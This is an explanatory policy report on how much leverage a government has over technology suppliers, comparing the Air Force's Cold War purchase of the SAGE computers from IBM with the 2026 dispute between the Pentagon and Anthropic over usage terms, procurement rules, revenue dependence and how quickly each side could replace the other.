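# What leverage a government has over a technology firm as its only buyer and as a minor customer

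## The government as only customer and as one customer among many

A government's influence over the technology it buys from private firms depends on who else is buying. In the 1950s IBM built the computers for SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defence system. The Air Force was the only possible customer for those machines, so when it wanted a design changed, IBM could not sell them to a less demanding buyer instead. In 2026, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells broadly the same models to the armed forces as to businesses and consumers, who bring in most of its revenue. If a defence official rejects its terms, the company still has its other customers.

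Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The US government is the single buyer of most major weapons, and the White House's *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, explains why this position is so strong. Many defence products have no civilian use, so a firm that develops a good one but fails to win the government's order has no market for it. American arms makers can sell abroad, but only under federal regulation, which in practice leaves the US government as the sole source of demand. It is therefore the only buyer partly because it controls sales to everyone else. A minor customer, by contrast, accounts for a small share of the seller's revenue.

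Leverage is the ability to get a firm to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. It depends on what each side still has if they make no deal. A weapons maker might be left with a design that nobody else is allowed to buy, while an AI firm would still have its whole commercial business. The government might have a second supplier, the skill to build the thing itself, or very little. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, report that the US military has in some cases come to rely so heavily on one vendor that it has little room to move to better or more secure platforms. A government in that position can need the firm more than the firm needs it, even as a minor customer.

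Many firms work for the government only through a prime contractor, which holds the main contract and hires subcontractors to supply parts of the work (Nicastro, 2024, *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*). AI developers are sometimes in this position. Their language models are among the tools in the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that the data company Palantir owns and licenses to the US military. An official who wants different terms for such a model may have to bargain with both the contractor and the developer.

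A Cold War defence contractor could have many customers even when its weapons had only one buyer. Before the industry consolidated in the 1990s, according to figures that the White House cites, firms with both defence and civilian business received roughly two-thirds of Pentagon spending on major weapon systems. Pure defence specialists received about 5 percent, compared with 60 percent today. The typical supplier of the 1960s or 1970s therefore had more other business to fall back on than its modern successor has, even though it could not sell the weapon itself to another buyer. A government that is the only buyer of a product usually has less power over the company than over the product.

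### Use rights and risk oversight

Officials who bargain with an AI firm may want use rights or risk oversight. Use rights are the government's freedom to use a product it has bought as it chooses. A dispute over them might concern whether an intelligence agency may run a model over data about the country's own citizens. Risk oversight is the government's ability to inspect, test, secure or stop a technology because of its dangers. An official seeking it might want to test a new model before release for knowledge that would help someone build a pathogen, or to make the developer protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode it) from foreign spies.

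Use rights cover what the buyer does with the product, but most of the dangers arise in the developer's own laboratories, from other customers' use of the product, or after a theft. A defence ministry could win permission to use a model for every purpose the law allows and still have no right to see the test results, delay a release or learn that someone had stolen the weights.

After its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon signed deals with other AI firms. Toh and Mullins judge that these deals probably give the military more freedom in how it uses the models. But the Pentagon mostly rents access to the technology, and they argue that this limits its capacity to oversee the models, algorithms and data pipelines behind operational decisions. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, examined the published part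 of OpenAI's agreement in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says that it runs the models only on its own cloud and keeps full discretion over the safety software around them, including classifiers that monitor use. If a classifier blocks a lawful use, it is unclear from the published text whether the Pentagon can have it removed. The permission may therefore be narrower than it looks, and an outside inspector would still need access to systems that OpenAI runs.

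A government can also have oversight of a technology without rights to use it. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) describes the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department body that tests models with the developers' consent. Some companies have given it access to new systems before release. It also worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic to find out whether leading models hold dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms on use, so officials could infer little from its willingness to have a model tested about what it would let them do with one. One weakness of voluntary testing as oversight is that companies can withdraw their consent.

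When a government bought a Cold War weapon, it took the whole output, so no other customers could misuse it, and one contract could cover design, security, testing and use. With an AI firm that has millions of other users, a contract for the government's own use doesn't automatically cover theirs. A government that needs both terms for its own use and safeguards on everyone else's has to ask for both, and may have to get them by different means.

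### How the US government buys

The form of a contract determines whose terms the bargaining starts from. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that most Pentagon purchases fall under defence procurement statutes, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is the standard rulebook for federal buying, and a defence supplement to the FAR. Part 15 of the FAR governs negotiated purchases, and Tillipman judges that it gives agencies the widest latitude to write their own terms on usage, data, transparency and governance. Standard contracts can also bring cost accounting rules and certified pricing data, which let officials see what a supplier really spends. The process takes time and paperwork, and agencies often avoid Part 15 for AI because the technology moves faster. Cost audits show whether the government is overpaying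 but reveal very little about what a model can do, so they are no substitute for oversight of its risks.

Commercial purchases, the most common route for AI, follow Part 12 of the same rulebook. Agencies must buy commercial products when these meet their needs. Under the official *FAR Overhaul* text, they accept the vendor's customary public licence for commercial software if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The government should have only the rights in that licence, and agencies generally may not require a vendor to provide technical information that it does not customarily give the public. The text also bars contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, exempts nearly all commercial purchases from the cost accounting standards, and directs agencies to rely on the contractor's own inspection and testing of commercial services. An agency can ask for more,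 but the vendor has to agree and may want to be paid for it. The vendor's acceptable use policy, its list of forbidden uses, therefore applies by default.

An individual agency can have even less room to negotiate than this suggests. Many agencies get AI as an added feature of software they already license, such as Microsoft Copilot, and would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the terms for the AI. Others order through a schedule of contracts that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has already negotiated, and they generally cannot override a use policy in the master agreement. Commercial buying puts the vendor's restrictions on use into the contract, and it also makes it hard for the government to obtain audit rights, transparency requirements and protection against lock-in. Tillipman considers the second problem more serious, contrary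 to much of the public argument about AI companies dictating to the military.

An other transaction agreement is a contract outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, with terms set mostly by negotiation. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes officials and firms as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed the Pentagon's advanced research agency to use these agreements for research projects in 1989, and later extended the power to the whole department and to prototypes and production. They are meant to attract companies that find the standard rules too slow or too intrusive, though the category of "nontraditional" contractor is broad enough that GAO includes Microsoft. Spending grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the defence secretary made the agreements the default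 for programmes on the department's software acquisition pathway. The Pentagon used them in 2025 for its awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Negotiating terms from scratch favours whichever side bargains better. An agency can secure broad use rights or testing rights, and a firm can add restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that the exemptions also remove rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition. Losing the competition rules may weaken the government's leverage, since the Pentagon's own guide to the agreements tells officials that competition strengthens their negotiating position. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) points out that the statutes still tie the agreements to research or prototypes, among other conditions, even as executive orders push for wider use.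 Officials do not always want to keep this flexibility. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly to see the contractor's costs more clearly.

Anyone reading a contract also has to check which rules apply, because the FAR is undergoing its first complete rewrite since the 1980s. Agencies first adopted new text part by part through temporary deviations. Formal rulemaking followed, and according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), regulators proposed a first set of rules on June 23, 2026 and a second, covering Parts 12 and 15 among others, on September 18. The proposals go further than the temporary text. Some current contracts fall under the original rules and others under the temporary ones, and contracts signed once the rules are final will fall under those.

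### Public money and private technology

The US government once commissioned the most advanced computers but now buys AI on commercial terms. Ben Buchanan, a former White House special adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council director, give a historical explanation in their *Foreign Affairs* article. They write that nuclear weapons and power, space travel, stealth, personal computing and the internet came either directly from US government efforts or from work with significant public funding, whereas the scaling up of AI "has been essentially a private-sector activity". In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost exclusively from the private sector. With nuclear weapons and space, he said, private firms may have done the work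 but "the government's cutting the check".

Buchanan and Collins give a commercial explanation. Nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate market, so only a government would pay for them. AI firms found huge demand early, and investors now fund projects on a scale that once required government money. The computing that AI needs also grew out of cloud infrastructure, which private companies had already mastered. Buchanan and Collins use this history to argue for a bargain in which the state helps with energy, talent and security, and the firms help the state adopt AI. Buchanan discloses in the article that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic, which is relevant to their proposal but does not change the history.

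The claim holds for the past decade but needs qualifying for earlier periods. The two authors acknowledge that AI has roots in government-funded science and still benefits from public research. Nextgov's *Funding the future* traces those roots to the late 1950s, when US defence agencies funded early experiments with neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models. The field then depended on public money for decades.

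A government's leverage over a firm comes less from past funding than from money the firm still needs, or from rights written into the contract when the funding was provided. Personal computing is on the list of publicly supported technologies, but its makers sold mostly to private customers. In a clearer example, taxpayers paid for the development of the Maven Smart System, as Toh and Mullins note, but Palantir owns it.

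The U.S. government oversaw the risks of railroads by making law, without being their main customer. Private companies planned and built most of the American network, but the government set rules on track gauges, air brakes and couplings, which Buchanan and Collins credit with making trains faster and safer.

An official judging a government's leverage over a firm should therefore first measure how much each depends on the other, since contract size alone can mislead. The next step is to study the history of sole buying, which gives a realistic idea of what governments obtained even from the strongest purchasing position. The chip and software industries show how a government loses that position. The official can then weigh the instruments in order of force, from contract terms and inducements, through exclusion from government business, to compulsory orders and statutes.

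## Measuring how much the government and the firm need each other

An official can measure how far a government and a firm depend on each other in four steps:

1. Work out the direct share, the part of the firm's revenue that the government itself pays.
2. Estimate the indirect share, the part that comes from customers who also sell to the government and may follow its wishes.
3. Find out how fast each side could replace the other.
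4. List the harm the government could do to the firm by means other than not buying, and ask how likely the courts are to allow it.

The government's share of the firm's revenue shows how much money the firm could lose if the two stopped doing business, and the time each side would need to replace the other shows how long the disruption would last. A simple bargaining model shows why other kinds of harm matter most when the firm sells little to the government.

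### Why dependence gives power

In the textbook account of monopsony, a sole buyer that wants more of a product has to raise the price it pays for every unit, so it limits its purchases and pays less than the last unit is worth to it. As a fraction of the price, this gap, called the markdown, equals one divided by the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price rises by 1 percent. If the buyer pays 100 per unit, the last unit is worth 150 to it when the elasticity is 2 and 102 when the elasticity is 50. When a minor customer offers less, sellers with plenty of other customers sell to them instead, so the minor customer faces a very high elasticity and gets almost no markdown.

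That formula suits a market with many small sellers and a single price. Governments usually negotiate with a few large firms, and they want inspections and permitted uses as well as a low price. Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) gives a more general account, defining one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. Dependence rises with how much a party wants what the other controls, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) applies this to organisations and separates the size of an exchange from its criticality, meaning whether the organisation could keep working without it. Electricity may be a small part of a factory's costs, but the factory stops without it. Similarly, a government may spend little on one firm's models but be unable to run important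 operations without them.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate how two sides would divide the value of a deal. Suppose the deal is worth 100 points in total, and each side has a fallback, which is what it gets without a deal. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If they can divide the value freely, each side gets its fallback plus half of what is left of the 100 points after subtracting both fallbacks. With a fallback of *s* for the seller and *b* for the buyer, the seller gets (100 + *s* − *b*)/2 and the buyer gets the rest. The points can represent more than money, so a seller can give some up by cutting its price or by accepting audits it would rather avoid.

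| Situation | Seller's fallback | Buyer's fallback | Gain from a deal | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole buyer | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Minor customer | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Minor customer with a threat | −20 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Same threat, upheld half the time | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a deal between the government and the firm is worth 100, and they split evenly whatever it adds beyond what each could get without it. When the government is the only buyer, it can turn to a second supplier or its own engineers, which is worth 40 to it, while the firm has nobody else to sell to. The deal adds 60, so the government gets 70 and the firm gets 30. When the government is a minor customer, the firm can use the same staff and computers for other clients, which is worth 60. If the government's alternative is now worth 20, the deal adds only 20 and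 the firm gets 70. If the government can threaten the firm's other business, so that refusing would leave the firm at minus 20, the government gets 70 again. If the firm expects the courts to let the threat stand only half the time, its alternative is worth 20 on average and the two sides split the value evenly.

Finding better alternatives helps a minor customer much less than a threat does. If the government raised its fallback from 20 to 40, its share would rise from 30 to 40. If its fallback rose above 40, the two fallbacks would add up to more than 100 and no deal would be worth making.

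In the table, the government loses nothing by carrying out its threat, which is rarely true. If it lost 30, its fallback would be minus 10 and its share would drop from 70 to 55. But the courts may protect the firm less than the last row implies, because customers can leave while a case is pending. If a threat the courts strike down still lowered the firm's fallback from 60 to 40, the government would get 55 instead of 50.

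### The direct share

Lockheed Martin, the largest American weapons maker, comes close to having the US government as its only buyer. According to its annual report, 73 percent of its $71 billion in sales in 2024 came from the US government and 26 percent from international customers, some of whom bought through the US government's military sales programme. Palantir earned about $1.2 billion of its $2.9 billion in revenue, or roughly 42 percent, from the US government that year. Losing that customer would have severely damaged Palantir, but it would still have had a large commercial business.

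By contrast, a Pentagon award is a small share of revenue for the large AI developers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. If OpenAI had collected the full $200 million of its 2025 Pentagon award in a single year, the award would have been about 1 percent of that revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so an award of the same size would be less than 0.1 percent.

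Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. That averages at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was roughly $14 billion in February 2026 and had passed $19 billion by March 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company reported $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an analysis for investors. The agreement's yearly average was therefore at most 0.7 percent of annualised revenue in February and 0.2 percent in May.

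Anthropic said that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

These percentages can be misleading. Annualised revenue can be much higher than the money a firm has received. In March 2026, Anthropic's annualised projection was above $19 billion, but its finance chief said it had earned just over $5 billion in total since entering the market. Government payments can also reach a developer indirectly. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, through partners' platforms, so some of that spending may not appear as government revenue in Anthropic's accounts.

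A firm may also care more about a government's future business than its present orders. In a court declaration listed by The Standard, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that annualised revenue from public sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. The company expected more than half a billion dollars from them in 2026 and several billion within five years. The 2026 forecast was still under 4 percent of the February total.

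### The indirect share

In March 2026 Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier and keep its products out of contractors' government work. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes the court statement of Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao. He estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers read the government's actions as forbidding only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Across the whole business, the loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars".

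The second figure is much larger because it counts what customers spend on Claude for all their work. A contractor might spend $10 million a year on Claude, $1 million of it on Pentagon projects. On the narrow reading, Anthropic would lose the $1 million. If the contractor feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger its government contracts, Anthropic would lose all $10 million. Rao expected defence contractors and other firms that depend on the Pentagon to be the most likely to take this wider view, and estimated that it could cut revenue from them by 50 to 100 percent. The total for the business was adjusted for how likely each customer was to take that view.

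An official can estimate the indirect share of another firm in the same way, by multiplying each customer's spending by the chance that it would leave and adding up the results. That chance depends on how much the customer needs the government and how much it needs the product. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the designation because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. A company that gets most of its revenue from the government and can easily change models has a strong reason to comply. Microsoft, which has a large commercial business, concluded after its lawyers studied the rule that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Anthropic publicly argued for the same narrow reading because customers who accepted it might stay.

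Some customers with no obvious defence work reacted too. According to sworn claims listed by The Standard, the dispute disrupted talks, worth about $180 million in total, with financial institutions, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. A partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic lost more than $100 million in expected business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts.

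A government can also put pressure on a firm through its investors, and revenue shares do not measure that pressure. Rao told the court that Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors because its sales could not yet pay for the computing it needed. One major investor had reported that the Pentagon was contacting companies in its portfolio about their use of Claude. Rao argued that if investors hesitated, Anthropic would fall behind in computing, lose customers and find it even harder to raise money.

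Rao's estimates came from a company trying to prove irreparable harm, which gave it a reason to choose high numbers. The court blocked the government's measures on March 26, before most of the predicted losses could occur, and Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled between early March and May. Nobody can say how much faster it would have grown without the dispute. Anthropic still treated the risk as serious enough to warn of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" in the prospectus for its public share sale, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. A customer that provides less than 1 percent of revenue could not cause such harm simply by cancelling its own orders.

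### How fast each side could replace the other

Anthropic could replace the Pentagon's money very quickly, whereas Lockheed Martin has no comparable alternative. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $5 billion in a few weeks of early 2026, 50 times the maximum yearly value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 80 percent of its revenue came from businesses, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. That revenue could shrink if businesses cut their spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent.

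The Pentagon was in a weak position at the start of the dispute because it relied on a single model. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, later recalled when defence leaders realised how indispensable the company had become. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the armed forces were using Claude extensively in the war with Iran, and some officials privately wanted to keep it. On February 27 President Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.

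Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in Scientific American. Breaking Defense reported that Michael told a conference in March that OpenAI's models were already running and that the four leading models were proving largely interchangeable. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its daily AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's Pentagon divorce is the first real test of centralised AI governance* (2026), an opinion article in The Monexus.

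On September 10, nearly two weeks after the six months ran out, Michael said about 90 percent had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covers classified systems, so this figure and the June one may not measure the same thing. The work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without affecting operations.

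The switch therefore took a little over half a year. It is less certain how well the replacements work, because the public assurances come from people with a stake in them. Michael had led the failed negotiations, and Palantir sells the platform that had to change models. Michael said Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference more to features missing from the military's platform, such as the ability to build agents, than to the models on it.

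The Pentagon was also already working with several of Anthropic's rivals that had comparable models, an advantage a government can't count on. Anthropic had obtained its facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may handle classified information, only after 18 months of vetting. A replacement that had to start that process in February 2026 would not have been cleared by the deadline. Any estimate of replacement time should include clearances and security testing as well as the technical work.

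Replacement times also differ between one firm's products, so an agency can easily do without a company's older model and still badly want its newest one. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic was briefing senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos, according to news reports that the district court cited.

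Michael has since said it was a mistake to rely on only one model, whichever company supplied it. He said the Pentagon will "never again" depend on a single AI provider, as reported in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Having several suppliers should strengthen the department in its next dispute, since it could change models without waiting half a year.

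The government found it much harder to do without SpaceX. In June 2025 the president fell out with Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, and threatened to cancel its contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the administration had reviewed the contracts and concluded that it could not cancel most of them, because they were too important to the Defense Department and NASA. SpaceX had the only American spacecraft that regularly carried astronauts to the International Space Station. Developing and certifying a new crewed spacecraft takes years, much longer than the months it can take to switch language models if a good rival exists.

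SpaceX also needs the government. The company called strong relationships with US agencies critical to its business in its share-offering documents, according to the Deccan Chronicle article. When each side depends heavily on the other, neither has a good alternative, so a threat by either to walk away is hard to believe.

### Harm by means other than not buying

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026 and threatened much more than the loss of a contract. He told them that if the company did not accept "all lawful uses" within three days, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. Alternatively, the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to supply what national security requires. In the bargaining example,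 these threats are attempts to lower the seller's fallback from 60 towards minus 20.

Departments that buy little from a firm can take some of the strongest measures against it. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two new Anthropic models, and the company disabled the models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Cancelling a contract could not have stopped sales to every customer. The department later lifted the restrictions.

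To compare such measures, an official needs to estimate the revenue each could stop, its chance of surviving in court, and its cost to the government. The chance in court can be hard to judge even late in a case. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court ruled largely for Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The even odds in the bargaining example are therefore plausible. Anthropic also warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ended, which supports the assumption that even an overturned threat does lasting harm.

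The harm to the government is easy to overlook. Trade associations told the district court that their members, many of them contractors, had to re-engineer products they sell to the government because the products contained Anthropic's technology. After the export restrictions, David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such orders could discourage research and that foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries. If many did, the government would have less control over the technology that other countries use.

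### Terms a firm will not trade

The bargaining model does badly at explaining Anthropic's refusal to sign. If the 100 points stand for the $100 million a year that the Pentagon agreement could bring in, then a loss of $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" can mean, is 2,000 points. Even if the company had thought the threat had only a one-in-ten chance of standing, its fallback would have been minus 140 points, and under the model it would have accepted a deal worth minus 30.

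Nash's solution assumes that each side would trade any term for enough in return, but Anthropic treated two terms as non-negotiable. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The company told the court that giving up those limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A firm can strengthen its bargaining position by calling a term non-negotiable, so an official can check this by looking for times when the firm gave up money for a principle. By its own account, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue, more than the Pentagon agreement's ceiling, by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

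The company's legal form also makes such refusals easier. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Directors of an ordinary company would find it harder to defend risking billions of dollars over a $200 million agreement.

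Commercial reasons may also explain Anthropic's refusal. The company may have expected the courts to stop the threat quickly, or feared that by giving way it would lose staff and customers who valued the limits. It may also have thought that yielding once would lead to further demands. The model covers a single deal and leaves out what others learn from either side's conduct. The government had a similar reason to hold firm, since other AI companies were watching.

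The government had also limited its own room to negotiate. In a January 9 memorandum, Hegseth had required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an any-lawful-use clause, which bars the vendor from restricting lawful uses. Because this rule and Anthropic's two limits were fixed, a higher price could not resolve the disagreement, though different wording might have. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

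Before deciding how hard to push, an official should sort the terms the government wants by how willing the firm is to negotiate them. Anthropic was open to negotiating most of its terms. By January 2026, weeks before Hegseth made any threat, its usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

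## What a sole buyer could demand, and where it still lacked control

In the 1950s the US Air Force could tell the builders of SAGE, its air-defence network, what to make and when to stop, but it could not keep the project near its budget and did not always know what its own designers were working on. Anyone who uses Cold War contracting as the model of government control over technology has to account for both the Air Force's authority and these limits on it.

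### How the Air Force bought SAGE

SAGE linked radar stations across North America to computer centres, where officers could follow aircraft on screens and direct fighters and missiles against Soviet bombers. At the Air Force's request, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to design the system. IBM helped the laboratory design the main computer and then built it. According to IBM's history of the project, Western Electric contributed the buildings, Burroughs oversaw communications between sites, and the System Development Corporation (SDC), an offshoot of the RAND research institute, delivered the software.

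The Air Force began with a choice of suppliers. It kept a rival design from the University of Michigan in contention until 1953, and IBM had to compete hard for the computer contract. Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's president, recalled working harder for it than for any other sale. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work at MIT, preferred IBM partly because its research, factory and maintenance staff had close ties. Forrester's engineers had already built an advanced computer, Whirlwind, so the Air Force had advisers who understood the product at least as well as IBM.

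IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). IBM's own history gives a price of $30 million per machine, or about $1.7 billion in all, so the two figures probably cover different things. On either figure, SAGE was a modest share of IBM's revenue. American Heritage's *1950s International Business Machines* (2025) reports that IBM's gross revenue grew from $700 million in 1956 to $2.6 billion in 1962, which suggests a total of around $11 billion over those seven years. SAGE would be about 5 percent of that on the lower figure and 15 percent on the higher.

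The Air Force accounted for a much larger share of IBM's computer business than of its total sales. IBM says that SAGE brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and the National Research Council found that federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s. Total sales therefore understate the Air Force's leverage, because IBM hoped to lead a new industry and the government was paying for much of what the company learned about it.

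SDC depended on the Air Force far more. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a history of these systems, reports that SDC's air-defence work once brought in $40 million a year but had fallen to $5 million by 1971. IBM used what it had learned from SAGE in an airline reservation system and other commercial products. The Air Force had paid for IBM to learn this but had no say over who else benefited.

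The project went far over budget. In December 1955 the Air Force planned 46 centres by 1961 at a cost of $1.161 billion. Volmar counts only 22 that it finished, though other histories count 23 or 27. Volmar estimates that the project cost $11 billion, and the National Research Council gives a range of $8 billion to $12 billion. These estimates may cover more than the original plan did, but even the lowest is nearly seven times the planned amount, for about half the centres.

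Some of the loss of control was deliberate. Norman Taylor, one of the designers, recalled that the Lincoln Laboratory built a very large computer memory without asking its steering committee. The laboratory paid for it from a research fund that it could spend without explanation. Taylor credited this freedom with the project's success, so tighter supervision might have given the Air Force a worse computer.

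The government was also less of a single buyer than it seemed. In 1951 the Navy's research office, which funded Whirlwind, planned to cut the project's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000. The Air Force provided its own money, and the laboratory kept going. A supplier that has the government as its only customer may still be able to play one department off against another.

The armed services could also block each other. The Army was developing its own system, Missile Master, to control its anti-aircraft missiles. In 1956 General Earle Partridge, the Air Force officer in charge of continental air defence, asked for SAGE to direct all the weapons. Defence Secretary Charles Wilson let the Army keep Missile Master as long as it could take instructions from SAGE. A conference the next year to plan joint tests needed representatives from eight military commands and five contractors, and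 the tests had only just begun by late 1959. No contract with IBM could have settled this dispute between two parts of the customer.

### The tools of a sole buyer

Defence officials had nine main tools for controlling their contractors. Most served to hold down prices or make sure that weapons worked, and only the clearances existed mainly to control a danger.

| Tool | What officials could see or stop | Main purpose |
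|---|---|---|
| Payment for research and design | The specification, and the design as it took shape | Performance, and risk where the specification covered it |
| Cost-reimbursement contracts | Spending by item, including items they refused to pay for | Price |
| Certified cost data | The figures behind a proposed price | Price |
| Cost accounting standards | Whether a firm charged its costs to the right contract | Price |
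| Government auditors | The firm's books | Price |
| Resident plant representatives | Work in progress, defects and delays | Performance, and some risk |
| Facility and personnel clearances | Who controlled the firm, who handled secrets and how they guarded them | Risk |
| Technical data rights | The drawings and manuals needed to repair a product or have another firm make it | Price and performance |
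| Power to change or end the work | Any part of the project | Price, performance and risk |

Some of the fullest evidence on these powers comes from firms that resented them. *Monopsony* (1973), a study commissioned by the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for aircraft and missile makers, set out to show that the government had too much power over its suppliers. Its complaints are one-sided but describe in detail what the regulations allowed.

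Officials who paid for a design could specify it before anyone built it. The Air Force, for example, had two computers installed at each SAGE centre so that one could take over if the other failed. The government often paid for the factory too. Acquisition Talk's *Has bargaining power flipped from government to contractor?* (2020) quotes the historian Elliott Converse, who found that the industry put almost $2.5 billion into new equipment during the Korean War and that public money covered over four-fifths of it. In the mid-1950s the government owned about 70 percent of the floor space of 12 major aircraft makers. In some cases it dictated a company's management structure or chose its top managers, which an ordinary customer could not demand.

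Nobody could predict the cost of an untried weapon, so the government often used cost-reimbursement contracts, which covered the contractor's costs and added a fee. This gave officials a reason to examine every expense. They refused to pay for interest, charitable gifts and most advertising, and by 1968 the costs they disallowed exceeded 1.7 percent of sales on Pentagon contracts, up from 0.4 percent in 1953. A separate Renegotiation Board could take back profits it considered excessive, even on fixed-price contracts.

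Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a contractor negotiating a large contract without adequate competition had to certify that its cost data were accurate, complete and current. If the data were not, the government could recover the overcharge. Cost accounting standards required firms to assign costs consistently, so that they could not charge a commercial product's expenses to a government contract. Auditors checked the books against both sets of rules. The trade association said the government could obtain "virtually complete information" about the industry's costs.

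These price controls had some effect. The association cites a GAO study of 74 large contractors, which earned 4.3 percent of sales on defence work between 1966 and 1969 and 9.9 percent on comparable commercial work. Their returns on invested capital differed less, at 11.2 percent for defence work and 14 percent for commercial work. That calculation left out capital that the government supplied, and a firm that uses a government factory can accept a smaller margin on its sales.

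The military stationed resident representatives at major plants to follow the work and inspect it before acceptance. Regulations also gave the government a veto over seven kinds of management decision: what a firm made itself and what it subcontracted, its choice of subcontractors, its imports, its financial reporting, its engineering and planning systems, its wage rates, and its overtime. All seven concern how the business is run, though a veto over subcontractors or imports could also keep an untrustworthy supplier's products out of a weapon.

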